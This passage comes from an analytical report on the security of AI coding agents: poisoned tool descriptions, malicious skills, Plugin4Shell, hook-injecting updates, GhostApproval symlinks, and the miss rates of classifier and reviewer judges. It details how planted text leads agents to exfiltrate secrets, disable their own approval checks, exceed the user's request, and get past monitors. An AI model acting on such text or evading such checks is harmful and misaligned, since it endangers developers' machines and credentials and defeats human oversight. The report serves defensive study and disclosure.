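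Organisations can already close this security gap on machines they manage by using Claude Code's centrally controlled settings, which no project file can override. An administrator can use them to disable a project's tool servers or allow only named ones. In Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools*, Adversa AI's technology chief Alex Polyakov says he has not often seen companies use these settings securely. This is one vendor's impression, but it seems plausible because someone has to find and configure the settings.

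In build pipelines, which automatically test proposed changes, Anthropic's official GitHub Action runs Claude Code without a terminal, so no trust dialog can appear. The action also enables a project's tool servers automatically. If the pipeline runs on a branch from an outside contributor, a tool server in that branch starts without anyone approving it. Adversa AI tried this on its own repository, and within seconds its collection server received the variables available to the job, including a planted secret. How much a real attacker could take depends on which secrets the pipeline provides to such runs. Adversa AI recommends running the agent only on reviewed branches, requiring a person to review changes to tool-server files, and keeping production credentials away from any job that handles untrusted code.

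### Tool servers and skills from elsewhere

Developers also install tool servers and skills separately from any project. When they do, they are deciding to trust a publisher, and that decision can last for years.

A tool description should explain what the tool does and what input it needs. In tool poisoning, the publisher adds instructions for the model to the description, such as telling it to include private data whenever it calls a certain tool. The attack can work even if the model never calls the poisoned tool, because the description is already in the prompt when the model chooses another tool.

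A tool's publisher can change its description after the user approves the tool at installation, even in the middle of a conversation. Unless the harness compares the new description with the old one, the user's permission for a harmless tool carries over to whatever replaces it under the same name.

Skills have a similar weakness when they refer to instructions stored elsewhere. The security company AIR demonstrated this with a skill that offered to build a landing page with one of Google's design tools. According to The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, AIR submitted it to a marketplace repository with about 36,000 GitHub stars and promoted it with an Instagram advertisement. The stars belonged to the whole repository, but a new user could mistake them for endorsements of the skill. Every scanner AIR tried marked the skill as safe.

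A scanner examines a skill's package as it exists at the time of the scan and can't detect later edits to a linked page. The Hacker News (2026) therefore advises users to check what a skill points to and to check it again after changes. AIR's skill collected only email addresses, but the company argues that an attacker in the same position could have read files or reached internal systems.

Criminals have also used delayed changes. In The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale*, the security company Zenity Labs describes a campaign on skills.sh, a public registry run by the cloud company Vercel. The attackers copied real skills under slightly misspelled names, waited for downloads to accumulate, then changed the copies to steal credentials.

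The published figures for these cases measure different things, and none is a count of victims. AIR says its own skill reached about 26,000 agents, but no one else has confirmed this, and The Hacker News notes that AIR was launching a managed skill marketplace at the time. In separate research, AIR reports that 134,000 agents were using 925 skills whose repositories were no longer under their original maintainers' control. Zenity's figure of more than 1.7 million installs is the total number of downloads for one family of hostile skills, and one person or automated system can account for many downloads.

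A Claude Code plugin can bundle skills, helper agents, hooks and tool servers, according to Anthropic's reference manual, *Plugins 參考*. A user who installs a plugin for its written instructions may therefore also install programs that run automatically. Red Hat (2026) warns that every component inherits all the user's permissions and runs without a sandbox. A skill can call a command, which calls a script, which contacts a tool server, even though the user agreed only to the installation.

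### Plugin4Shell and the version nobody checked

Marketplaces can protect users from later changes to a plugin by pinning it, which means recording the exact snapshot of its code that a reviewer approved. In Git, the version-control program such projects usually use, a 40-character commit hash identifies the snapshot. The agent should then install only that snapshot, even if the plugin's owner later changes the repository.

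In May 2026, AIR found that Claude Code, Codex, Copilot and Gemini CLI requested the pinned snapshot but did not check that they had received it. AIR disclosed the flaw to the vendors in June and published it in September as Plugin4Shell. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) explains that Claude Code, Codex and Copilot treated a commit hash as if it could refer only to a commit. Git also allows a branch, which is a label the repository owner can move, to have a name that looks like a hash, and it gives the branch priority. The owner could therefore point the approved identifier to different code, and the agent would still report that it had installed the approved version. Gemini CLI had a different naming problem with the same result.

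A short check after the plugin downloads fixes this. The agent compares the snapshot in the folder with the pin and stops if they don't match. A marketplace can't do this for the agent because the substitution happens on the user's machine.

Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) gives the vulnerability's status as of 18 September. Remote code execution (RCE) lets an attacker run programs on someone else's computer.

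| Product | Status on 18 September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179 |
| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0 |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix released |
| Gemini CLI | No fix planned, because Google is retiring the product in favour of Antigravity |

For users of Copilot and Gemini CLI, this was a zero-day when AIR published it.

The attack is called "zero-click" because Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, so when a marketplace pins a newer version, the faulty download can happen again without any action by the user. The attacker must first control the plugin's repository, either as its original publisher or by taking it over. The attack also depends on the code host, because GitHub rejects branch names that look like full commit hashes, while Bitbucket and self-hosted Git servers allow them. IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli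 agenti AI* reports that GitHub cited its naming rule in response to the finding about Copilot. The researchers replied that Copilot also accepts plugins from other hosts.

AIR's *Plugin4Shell* claims in its title that the flaw affects millions of agents. Millions of people may use the four products, but fewer would have a plugin from a suitable host whose repository an attacker controls. AIR also writes that customers of its own marketplace and filter were not affected, though it argues that no marketplace can fully solve the problem. The missing check and the two vendors' fixes are better established than either claim.

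### Hooks that arrive in an update

A working pin ensures that the installed code matches the approved code, but it doesn't protect a user whose harness automatically accepts new versions that no one has reviewed. Li, Zhang and colleagues tested what happens when a harmless plugin receives an update that adds a hook (*A Blind Trust, the Bloody Thrust*, 2026). Their attacker controls the plugin's description and hook configuration, but can't inject prompts, exploit a bug or force anyone to install the plugin.

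In Claude Code, an update added three hooks to their test plugin. The harness treated the updated plugin as already accepted, so it loaded the hooks without notifying the user or asking her to approve each one.

The main experiment used 40 attack cases, with goals such as collecting credentials, altering source code and weakening the harness's own permissions. The researchers ran each case in 25 combinations of harness and model, for 1,000 runs in disposable environments with synthetic data. A run counted as a success only if a separate check confirmed every intended effect. Of the 1,000 runs, 770 succeeded, 34 partly succeeded and 196 failed. No harness explicitly blocked a run.

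| Harness | Attack success rate | Standard deviation across models (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes | 92.5% | 7.1 |
| WorkBuddy | 90.8% | 9.4 |
| OpenCode | 90.6% | 4.5 |
| OpenClaw | 81.9% | 1.1 |
| OpenHarness | 71.7% | 9.6 |
| Codex CLI | 65.0% | 0.0 |
| Claude Code | 52.5% | 2.5 |

Changing the model made almost no difference in Codex CLI, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In Codex CLI, the overall rate was 65% with every model tested. The flaw is in how the harness accepts and runs hooks, so training the model better against injection would not fix it. This result is unsurprising given the study's design, since the harness runs hooks without any decision by the model. The experiment does confirm that no hidden dependence on the model hinders the attack.

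The model mattered more in the other four harnesses because some hooks run only after the model takes a particular action, such as calling a certain tool. In OpenHarness, the attack success rate ranged from 62.5% with GitHub Copilot as the model service to 85% with Kimi K2.6. A model that doesn't call the tool prevents the attack only by accident, because the hook never runs.

The ranking of harnesses needs some care because the overall success rate depends on the mix of attack goals. Attacks on Claude Code nearly always failed when the goal was to alter source files or survive a restart, and always succeeded when the goal was to use up computing resources. On a separate set of 50 targets, the same type of attack succeeded in Claude Code 92% of the time. Li and colleagues also assumed that the user had installed the plugin and received the update, so even the 92.5% rate for Hermes applies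 only to such users, not to a randomly chosen user.

The team also tested a version of tool poisoning on those 50 targets. They converted hostile tool descriptions into hooks that only added text to the prompt, so the model still had to request the harmful action. These attacks succeeded on 28 targets, compared with 46 for hooks that carried out the action directly. The model's involvement, which Li and colleagues give as the reason for the difference, explains only part of it. In 12 of the 22 failures, the hook never started, so the planted text never reached the model. When the text did reach the model, the attack worked in 28 of 38 cases, or 74%.

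Scanning offered limited protection. The researchers prepared 40 hostile plugins and 40 harmless ones and ran three static checks, which examine files without executing them. Microsoft Defender found none of the hostile plugins. Semgrep, a tool that searches code for suspicious patterns, found 19 using rules the team selected, and a checker the team wrote for hooks found 20. Together, the three checks found 21 of the 40. None of them flagged a harmless plugin, but the harmless plugins were simple synthetic examples, and real ones might cause more false alarms.

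The team has told the affected vendors about its findings and was awaiting their responses when it published.

### Repairs that tie approval to content

The startup flaws in Claude Code call for a rule that nothing from a folder should run or change the harness's connections before the user trusts the folder. Adversa AI goes further and recommends that Claude Code ignore any file inside the project that approves the project's own tool servers or tool calls. This includes the "local" settings file, which supposedly belongs to the user but can also come from a hostile repository. Adversa AI also recommends that each new server require its own approval, with refusal preselected. Teams that share server configurations through their repositories would lose some convenience, since each member would have to approve them once.

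A harness should also record exactly what the user approved. It can hash the content and refuse to run anything that doesn't match, as long as it checks the files that actually arrived. For a tool server, the record has to include the tool descriptions. For a skill, the record can't cover a linked web page that the publisher can edit, so the harness should either store a reviewed copy or treat the page as untrusted tool output. The timing of the check also matters, because in later work Adversa AI used a disguised file copy to write the same Claude Code settings after the user had answered the trust question.

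A harness should ask for approval again when approved content changes. Li and colleagues examined a variant in which new hooks could not inherit a plugin's earlier approval, and concluded that the attack success rate would fall from 92% to zero. They derived the second figure from the structure of the attack and did not measure it, but the reasoning is sound because a hook that never loads can't run. They also recommend signatures that cover both a plugin's configuration and its programs.

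If a harness asked users to approve every plugin update, even a corrected spelling mistake, they might stop reading the requests. It would be more sensible to ask again when an update adds a hook, starts a new program, changes a tool's description or expands what the plugin may do. Edits to a skill's instructions are harder to classify because one changed sentence can redirect the model, so the harness may have to show users what changed or rely on a trusted reviewer.

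None of this limits the damage from an add-on that the user approves by mistake. Trent (2026), in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*, recommends treating the agent as untrusted code that an adversary can steer. For add-ons, that would mean giving each hook and tool server only the file and network access it needs, as Li and colleagues also advise. A formatting tool, for example, doesn't need to read the developer's login keys, and blocking that access would prevent a hostile update from stealing them.

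## Approving commands without asking a person

A coding agent can request hundreds of commands in one turn, and few developers would tolerate a harness that asked about every one. Harnesses therefore run many commands without asking. They rely on lists of allowed and forbidden commands, modes that accept whole classes of action, code that analyzes a command to check whether it can do harm, and, more recently, a second model that assesses the risk. All of these methods have to handle requests from a model that may have just read untrusted text.

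### Lists and modes

In Claude Code, an allow rule lets matching tool calls run, a deny rule blocks them, and an ask rule always produces an approval request. Users can write rules or create one by choosing "Yes, and don't ask again" in an approval request. If a user chooses this option for the project's tests, the saved rule covers `npm test` followed by anything. Anthropic says Claude Code offers this option only when the request can show everything the new rule would allow.

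An allow rule for `git log` lets the agent read a project's history without asking, while a rule for `git` followed by anything covers every git command, including some that start another program. A rule for Python covers any program the model can write. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands by June 2026. It adds that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python, which amounts to nearly the same thing. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI allowed every command beginning with "python". One configuration file permanently allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex in its accept-everything mode.

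Even a narrow approval rule can allow more than the user intended. A rule that lets an agent run the tests also lets it run any code in the test files, which the agent is often expected to edit.

Modes supply the answer for calls that no deny or ask rule covers. These are the main ones in Claude Code.

| Mode | What runs without a person's approval |
|---|---|
| Manual | File reads in the project, read-only commands, and anything an allow rule covers |
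| Accept edits | The same, plus file edits and simple file commands (including deletion) inside the working folder |
| Don't ask | The same as Manual, but the harness refuses everything else instead of asking |
| Auto | The same, minus very broad allow rules, plus edits in the project and whatever a second model passes |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything |

"Don't ask" mode suits unattended runs because no call waits for an answer. In bypass mode, deny rules still block calls and ask rules still trigger a prompt. Anthropic notes that allow rules have no effect, because the mode already allows every other call. A developer who lists only file reading as allowed and then switches to bypass mode therefore hasn't limited the agent to reading. Anthropic recommends bypass mode only for isolated environments such as containers and virtual machines, yet a quarter of interactive Claude Code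 sessions start in it.

### The order of the checks

When two rules disagree, the order in which the harness consults them decides the outcome. Anthropic documents six steps for programs that build on Claude Code:

1. Hooks run, and any of them can refuse the call.
2. A matching deny rule refuses it.
3. A matching ask rule sends it to a person.
4. The current mode may approve it.
5. A matching allow rule approves it, as does the harness's own list of harmless calls.
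6. Whatever remains goes to the user, or to code that answers for her.

A hook that approves a call doesn't bypass the deny and ask rules. A more specific allow rule doesn't override a broader deny rule either. If a user denies every command of a cloud provider's tool, an allow rule for one harmless command has no effect, because the harness stops checking rules once a deny rule matches.

Joshi proposes that any such order should meet two requirements. The harness should decide refusals before it consults modes, hooks, automatic checkers or people, and nothing later should turn a refusal into an approval. His own harness, Crewroom, does not meet the first requirement. Claude Code runs hooks before deny rules, but the refusals still stand, so the result is the same, with one exception. A plugin can include a "mod", a component that gives its own answer after the hooks have run. On a machine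 with centrally managed settings, or in a session signed in through a Team or Enterprise account, a mod's approval leaves refusals in place by default. In other sessions, it can approve a call that a deny rule refuses, so a user who installs such a plugin gives its publisher the power to override her deny rules.

Codex begins with the sandbox instead of a list of rules. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a command that stays within the sandbox's limits runs without review. If a command needs more, such as network access or a file outside the permitted folders, Codex sends an approval request to the user or, if the user has turned on automatic review, to a separate reviewer agent. After a refusal, the main agent receives the reviewer's reasons and must find a materially safer method or stop and ask. Users can also write rules that let commands with a given prefix run outside the sandbox,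 but a broad rule removes the boundary that the reviewer is supposed to guard.

Docker's *Permissions* describes an agent runtime that checks deny rules first, then allow rules, then ask rules. If one rule allows a call and another requires asking about it, Docker's runtime runs the call without asking, while Claude Code asks. A team that copied its rules from Claude Code to Docker's runtime could therefore lose approval requests it was counting on.

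### Why a shell command is hard to read

Approval rules for shell commands match the command's text, but the shell runs that text as a program. One line can contain several commands, fill in values as it runs, and start programs it doesn't name.

Joshi traces one of his own faults to a parser that was adequate for its original job of finding a command's name. The harness later relied on it to approve harmless commands, although it divided some lines into words differently from the shell. He concludes that approving and refusing commands need separate parsers, because a single parser can't be both exact and broad. To approve a command, the checker should interpret every character exactly as every supported shell would, and ask a person about anything else. To refuse one, it should interpret the command loosely and catch whatever might be dangerous. He also recommends testing each new approved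 form against a table of near misses to confirm that none of them is approved. This approach produces more approval requests for odd but harmless commands, and Crewroom doesn't yet meet the standard.

Claude Code splits a compound command into parts and runs it without asking only if every part qualifies, whereas a deny rule applies if any part matches, even one nested inside another. If a user permanently approves a compound command, the harness saves a separate rule for each part that needed approval, up to five. When it can't fully parse a command, it doesn't treat the command as read-only. It always asks for approval of commands longer than 10,000 characters, because its parser doesn't analyse anything that long. If it checked only the beginning of a long command and approved the rest, attackers could put the harmful part in the unchecked section.

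An allow rule for a program that starts other programs can approve more than intended. Claude Code ignores a few simple wrappers when matching commands to rules, such as one that adds a time limit, so a rule for running the tests also covers running them with a time limit. It doesn't ignore `npx` or `docker exec`, which run whatever command follows them, so a rule that allows either one with any arguments allows every command started through it. Anthropic advises writing a separate rule for each combination of runner and inner command. `find` searches for files but can also delete them or run a program on each one, and a broad allow rule for it doesn't approve those dangerous options. `git status` normally needs no approval, but it does if the same line first moves to another folder, because git may run programs stored there.

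The documentation also records gaps that later versions closed. It describes them as changes in behaviour, not vulnerabilities, and doesn't report that anyone exploited them.

| Assumption that failed | Repair in Claude Code |
|---|---|
| Approving a command also covers any file that the shell feeds into it | Version 2.1.257 checks the file against the user's rules |
| A deny rule written for a linked folder also protects the folder's real location | Version 2.1.268 applies the rule at both (macOS and Linux) |
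| Only the file-editing tools and ordinary output redirection write files | Version 2.1.269 also checks files written by the `tee` command |
| The checker recognises every form of a process listing that can reveal environment variables, where programs often keep secrets | Version 2.1.290 recognises more forms and asks |
| An allow rule for reading files can safely include files on other computers | Version 2.1.292 asks anyway, because on Windows the lookup alone can send the user's credentials to the other computer |

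Each repair covers one more way of doing something the harness already meant to control, and more repairs will probably be needed. Anthropic says that a deny rule stops the form of a command that Claude usually produces and "isn't a security boundary around the program". A rule against reading a secrets file stops the file tools and the commands that Claude Code recognises, but not a script that opens the file itself. Rules that try to limit downloads to one website by matching the address are fragile for the same reason. Lists of commands reduce the number of approval questions and prevent many accidents, but they are much weaker against a model that is following an attacker's text and can phrase the same action in another way. For restrictions that must hold, Anthropic's documentation refers users to the sandbox.

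### Settings that the agent can edit

In CVE-2025-53773, planted text led GitHub Copilot's model to turn off approval requests by editing a file in the project. Copilot correctly recognised the action as a project file edit and allowed it. Allowing such edits was safe only if they couldn't change Copilot's own limits, and this one could. Microsoft's patch requires the user to approve that particular change.

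A harness should store grants where the model can't write. Joshi requires this in every mode and for every way the model could change them, because protecting a file from the editing tool does little good if a shell command can change it. A scheduled prompt could also run the harness's own command for adding an allow rule, and a second agent program running inside the harness could loosen its own permission file. In each mode, Joshi's tests try to write to the grant file with the file tools and from a sandboxed shell, and every attempt must fail. Crewroom passes these tests. The safest place is a file outside the project that only the user can write to, though a team can't share it through the repository. Grants kept in memory need no file, but they disappear at the next restart.

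Claude Code saves lasting approvals of shell commands in a settings file inside the project's `.claude` folder, while approvals of file edits expire with the session. The folder is a protected path, and Anthropic states that the harness never automatically approves writes to protected paths, except in bypass mode and in planning sessions that can switch to it. An allow rule written in bypass mode has no effect at the time, because that mode ignores allow rules, but it would remain in the file when the user returned to Manual mode.

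An attacker can also try to fake the user's approval in the conversation, for example with a tool call whose description claims that the user has already agreed. This doesn't work against ordinary rules, because the harness enforces them in code. Neither the prompt nor a project's instruction file can change what Claude Code's rules allow. A model acting as reviewer has to judge from text whether the user consented, so the source of that text matters. In Codex, a user can overrule a refusal for one exact action and one retry. Codex records the decision as a message with developer rank, which planted text would have to imitate to forge the approval. The reviewer still checks the retry and can refuse it again.

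### A second model as the judge

In Claude Code's auto mode, a separate classifier model allows or blocks most actions that would otherwise need a person's approval. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reads, searches and calls covered by narrow allow rules skip the classifier. File edits inside the project also skip it, because a developer can review them later through version control. Auto mode ignores allow rules that would let arbitrary code run, such as those for interpreters, because they would exempt the most dangerous commands from review.

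| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex automatic review |
|---|---|---|
| What the judge reviews | Shell commands, web fetches, calls to outside tools, file operations outside the project | Requests to go beyond the sandbox, and tool calls that already need approval |
| What it receives | The user's messages and the agent's tool calls | The user's messages, the agent's visible replies, relevant tool calls and their outputs, and the exact request |
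| What the harness withholds | The agent's own messages and all tool outputs | The agent's hidden reasoning |
| When refusals end the attempt | After 3 in a row or 20 in a session, a person takes over, or an unattended run stops | After 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews, the turn stops |

Anthropic withholds the agent's messages from the classifier so that the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision, and withholds tool outputs because they can contain planted text. If planted text causes the agent to try to send secrets to an unknown address, the classifier sees only the attempt, which the user never requested. But without this material, when an agent cancels a job that the user didn't name, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's identifier or made it up. Still, Anthropic found that adding the withheld material made the classifier worse at catching actions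 that went beyond the user's request. Also removing the user's messages produced the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

As a second safeguard, a separate detector scans tool outputs for injected instructions and adds a warning to any suspicious output before the agent reads it. To succeed, an injection then has to get past the detector, get the agent to follow it, and produce an action that a classifier accepts as authorised, even though the classifier isn't given the injected text.

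According to Anthropic, the classifier's default instructions treat only the working folder and the repository's configured remote copies as trusted, and an organisation has to add its other repositories and storage. The classifier also distinguishes actions the user authorised from those only related to her goal. For example, a request to clean up old branches doesn't authorise deleting a batch of them from the shared server.

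OpenAI's reviewer, by contrast, sees tool outputs. This lets it check whether a request makes sense given what the agent found, but text that misled the main agent may also reach the reviewer. The reviewer can also look at files for missing context, though it rarely does. It can approve low-risk actions, and high-risk ones if the user has authorised them clearly enough. Trębacz and colleagues argue for a separate agent because the main one is trained to finish the task and may treat a boundary as another obstacle. Their red-teamers, who attack a system to find its faults, misled the reviewer into approving commands, and OpenAI calls the feature "not a deterministic security guarantee".

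### Misses and false alarms over 10,000 actions

A miss is a dangerous action that the judge allows, and a false alarm is a harmless one that it blocks. Both companies published rates from their own tests.

| Judge | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | 0.4% false alarms |
| Claude Code | 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | 17% missed |
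| Claude Code | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% missed |
| Codex | Real requests to leave the sandbox at OpenAI | 0.9% refused |
| Codex | Synthetic actions that went beyond the user's request | 9.7% missed |
| Codex | Synthetic prompt injections | 0.7% missed |

The Claude Code figures combine two stages. The first is a fast yes-or-no filter that errs towards blocking and would stop 8.5% of harmless calls on its own. The same model then reviews the flagged calls with written reasoning and clears most of them. On the 52 real cases, this second stage raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for similar actions could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The test also includes only actions that someone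 noticed.

Suppose an agent performs 10,000 actions, of which 20 are dangerous. The 20 is an assumption, since neither company publishes how often dangerous actions occur in ordinary use. If all 20 reach Claude Code's classifier, it would let 3 or 4 of them through at a 17% miss rate. It would also block about 40 of the 9,980 harmless actions (0.4%).

If *d* of *N* actions are dangerous, *m* is the miss rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate, the share of blocks that are justified is

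*d*(1 − *m*) / [*d*(1 − *m*) + (*N* − *d*)*f*].

The share of blocks that are correct here is 16.6 / (16.6 + 39.9), or about 29%. With only 2 dangerous actions in 10,000, that share falls to 4%, although the classifier is no worse. Users who see mostly mistaken blocks may start to overrule them, so it helps that the agent usually finds another method after a block without asking the user.

In Codex, most of the same 10,000 actions would never reach the reviewer. In an illustrative snapshot of internal use from Trębacz and colleagues, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to review. The reviewer refused 7. Codex continued in a safer way in 4 of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other 3. Without the reviewer, the user would have faced all 720 requests. If all 20 dangerous actions were among the 720, the published rates imply about 6 false alarms and 2 misses.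 If 10 of the 20 took place inside the sandbox, those 10 would run without review, and the reviewer would miss about 1 of the others. The sandbox would limit the damage from the unreviewed actions, but they could still ruin files in the project.

These results can't be used to rank the two products, because the tests differ. The 0.9% counts refusals of requests that users had approved, and some of those refusals may have been correct. OpenAI's 0.7% miss rate covers attempts to run remote code, steal secrets or upload data. The rate rose to 9.8% when the team included destructive deletion and data tampering, mainly because the reviewer judged those cases not serious enough to block.

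Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test in which Claude Code's auto mode missed 81% of risky actions across 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios about running and deploying software. Because of that ambiguity, the figure doesn't estimate the miss rate in everyday work. Many of the missed actions were edits to project files, which skip the classifier. These edits are assumed to be easy to undo, but that assumption doesn't hold when a configuration file in the project controls a live system.

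### Results under attack

The example treats dangerous actions as accidents that occur at a steady rate. An attacker looks for the ones that get through.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into real coding sessions for Anthropic, which then strengthened the classifier. On attacks that Anthropic had never received, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. The overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, though that figure includes the attacks Anthropic had used to make the improvements. Much of the gain came from giving the classifier more facts about its surroundings, such as whether a repository is public. In a separate study, auto mode blocked 89% of 1,053 dangerous commands, while people who saw them in approval requests blocked 13.6%.

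Anthropic also commissioned a comparison with Codex from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each in July 2026. No attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.8% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with automatic review. But without a judge, the average success rate was 0.09% against Anthropic's latest models and 19% against GPT-5.6 Sol. The Claude models resisted nearly every attack without the classifier, so the test provides very little evidence about auto mode itself. It is better evidence for OpenAI's reviewer, which cut successful attacks by more than two-thirds. OpenAI had released a newer version of that reviewer by the time Anthropic published the results.

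In July 2026, the AI Now Institute reported that text in a repository could lead the automatic checks in Claude Code and Codex to approve harmful code, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*. The tests covered four versions of Claude Code between 2.1.116 and 2.1.199, and Codex 0.142.4. The researchers informed Anthropic and OpenAI, although the finding fell outside both companies' disclosure policies. The article reports no reply or fix from either company.

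Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI told the magazine that the finding doesn't rule out using agents for defensive security work. He blames setups that give one process untrusted text, the ability to run commands and access to sensitive systems, with only a classifier separating them. OpenAI similarly advises that if too many routine actions need review, users should first adjust the sandbox to fit their normal work instead of teaching the reviewer to approve more.

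## What approval dialogs show and how people answer

Some tool calls still need the user's approval, either because no rule or classifier settles them or because she prefers to make the decision herself. Her approval protects her only if the request accurately describes the action and she reads and understands it. Vendors can correct inaccurate requests, but inattention is harder to fix because a developer who has approved hundreds of harmless requests has little reason to read the next one closely.

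### What a request has to convey

Suppose the agent setting up the cloned project asks to edit a settings file. The developer needs to know which file on her disk will change and what the change will do. If a checker in the harness flagged the request, she needs to know why. She also needs to know whether the edit is waiting for her answer or has already happened, since undoing the edit can't reverse what an attacker did in the meantime.

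The effect is the hardest of these to show because it depends on more than the command's text. In an example from *Shall We Approve?* (2026), an agent proposes the same clean-and-rebuild command in two workspaces with different contents. When the paper's automated approvers judged commands by their text, they blocked both dangerous commands and their harmless counterparts. Giving them predicted effects reduced harm but not wrongful blocks. Letting them observe the actual effects, with the option of restoring the earlier state, reduced both. These approvers were programs, but a person who reads only the command lacks the same information about its effects.

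A harmful effect can also build up over several steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Planted text in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a report. The agent then asks to send the report to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look right, and the request doesn't show that the report contains the rows the user wanted to keep private.

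The model often writes the approval request, so an agent that has followed planted text can attach a reassuring explanation to a dangerous command. Joshi therefore puts the harness's own reason in a labelled row above the model's words. He also recommends displaying hidden and direction-changing characters as visible codes, because such characters can disguise a command. When several requests are open, each needs its own identifier, or an answer may approve one that the user never saw.

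### GhostApproval

An approval request can also name the wrong target. *GhostApproval*, released by the cloud security company Wiz on 8 July 2026, describes this flaw and related ones in six coding assistants.

The attack relies on a symbolic link, a folder entry that redirects to a file somewhere else. In Wiz's test project, a file that looked like a settings file was a link to a sensitive file outside the project, such as the list of keys that can log in to the developer's computer. The README included an instruction to add a line to the settings file. When the developer asked the agent to set up the project, the agent followed the link and added the attacker's line to the sensitive file. If that file was the key list, the attacker could then log in without a password, provided the computer accepted remote logins from the attacker's network. A link to the terminal's startup file would instead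 let the attacker's commands run the next time the developer opened a terminal.

| Assistant | What the user saw | Vendor's response | Status on 8 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer | An undo button, after the write | Accepted the report | Fixed in language server 1.69.0 (CVE-2026-12958) |
| Cursor | A proposed edit under the link's name | Accepted the report | Fixed in version 3.0 (CVE-2026-50549) |
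| Google Antigravity | A request under the link's name | Accepted the report | Fixed on 22 May; CVE pending |
| Claude Code | A request under the link's name | Rejected it as outside the threat model | Current versions warn the user |
| Augment | No request | Acknowledged the report | No fix released |
| Windsurf | Accept and reject buttons, after the write | Acknowledged the report | No fix released |

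In Claude Code, the model's reasoning included the words "this is a symbolic link to the Claude settings file", but the harness then showed the user the prompt "Make this edit to project_settings.json?" The Hacker News explains that the assistants wrote with ordinary file operations, which follow links, but based the approval request on the path they were given. Having the model report the link would be a weak fix because planted text can influence what it reports, but the harness can look up the link's destination itself.

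In Windsurf and Amazon Q Developer, even an accurate dialog would have appeared too late to prevent the write. Augment also followed links when reading. When Wiz's researchers asked it about keys in the project, it read a dummy credentials file outside the project and disclosed the contents in the chat.

Amazon confirmed its fix in a public statement, and Cursor issued its own CVE. Wiz sells software that detects this attack, and SecurityWeek's *AI Coding Tools Tricked Into Hacking Developer Machine via Decades-Old Technique* notes that Google, one of the six vendors, owns Wiz. Wiz still rated the flaw in Google's product as critical. In May, Adversa AI had already described the same pattern in six agents, including GitHub Copilot and Grok Build. The Hacker News reported no sign that anyone had used GhostApproval in a real attack.

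### Whether the user consented

Anthropic told Wiz that the user had confirmed at the start of the session that she trusted the folder, and had then approved the edit. In its view, the approval request was not meant to protect against a malicious link inside a folder she trusted. Wiz objects that consent requires accurate information. The user agreed to change a settings file in the project, but the harness never asked her about the file that changed.

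Anthropic's position has some merit, since setting up a hostile project is dangerous even without an agent. A vendor that takes this position has to rely on the startup trust dialog for most of the protection. Later approval requests mainly help the user catch the agent's mistakes. They should still name the right file, because a legitimate project can also contain a link to a location the user doesn't expect.

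If Wiz is right, every approval request must be accurate, whatever the user agreed to earlier. The harness would have to resolve the link before asking, warn the user if the destination is outside the project, and write nothing until they answer. Wiz leaves open whether the tool or the user should be responsible for recognising a hostile project. But it has the better argument about what the dialog should show, because the harness can find the destination almost instantly, while the user would have to inspect each file before approving an edit to it.

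Anthropic's software now does much of what Wiz recommends. According to Wiz, Claude Code 2.1.173 and later resolve links and warn before writing to sensitive files. Anthropic says it added the warning after an internal review and first shipped it in version 2.1.32 on 5 February, nine days before Wiz submitted its report. But Wiz lists the later version 2.1.42 as affected, and neither company explains the discrepancy.

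### One harmful request in 2,000

Habituation is the loss of attention that comes with seeing the same thing repeatedly. Suppose one approval request in 2,000 is harmful. A developer who approves everything is right 99.95% of the time but stops no attacks. People in Anthropic's study caught 13.6% of harmful requests. A developer who matches that rate and never refuses a harmless request is right 99.957% of the time. The two developers would hardly notice a difference in their daily work, because almost nothing they approve causes harm.

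Reading carefully also takes a lot of time. In an experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people with the most informative dialog took a median of 33 seconds per decision. At that speed, finding one harmful request among 2,000 would take about 18 hours of review.

### Approval rates and what they can show

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%. Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users approve by reflex, but the rate alone isn't enough to show this. If one request in 2,000 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve even more of the requests, 99.95%.

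Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, but they may do so because the plans are poorly designed rather than dangerous. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) found that developers most often interrupt an agent because it misunderstood the task (65%), while 34% said they interrupt because it is about to run a risky or destructive command.

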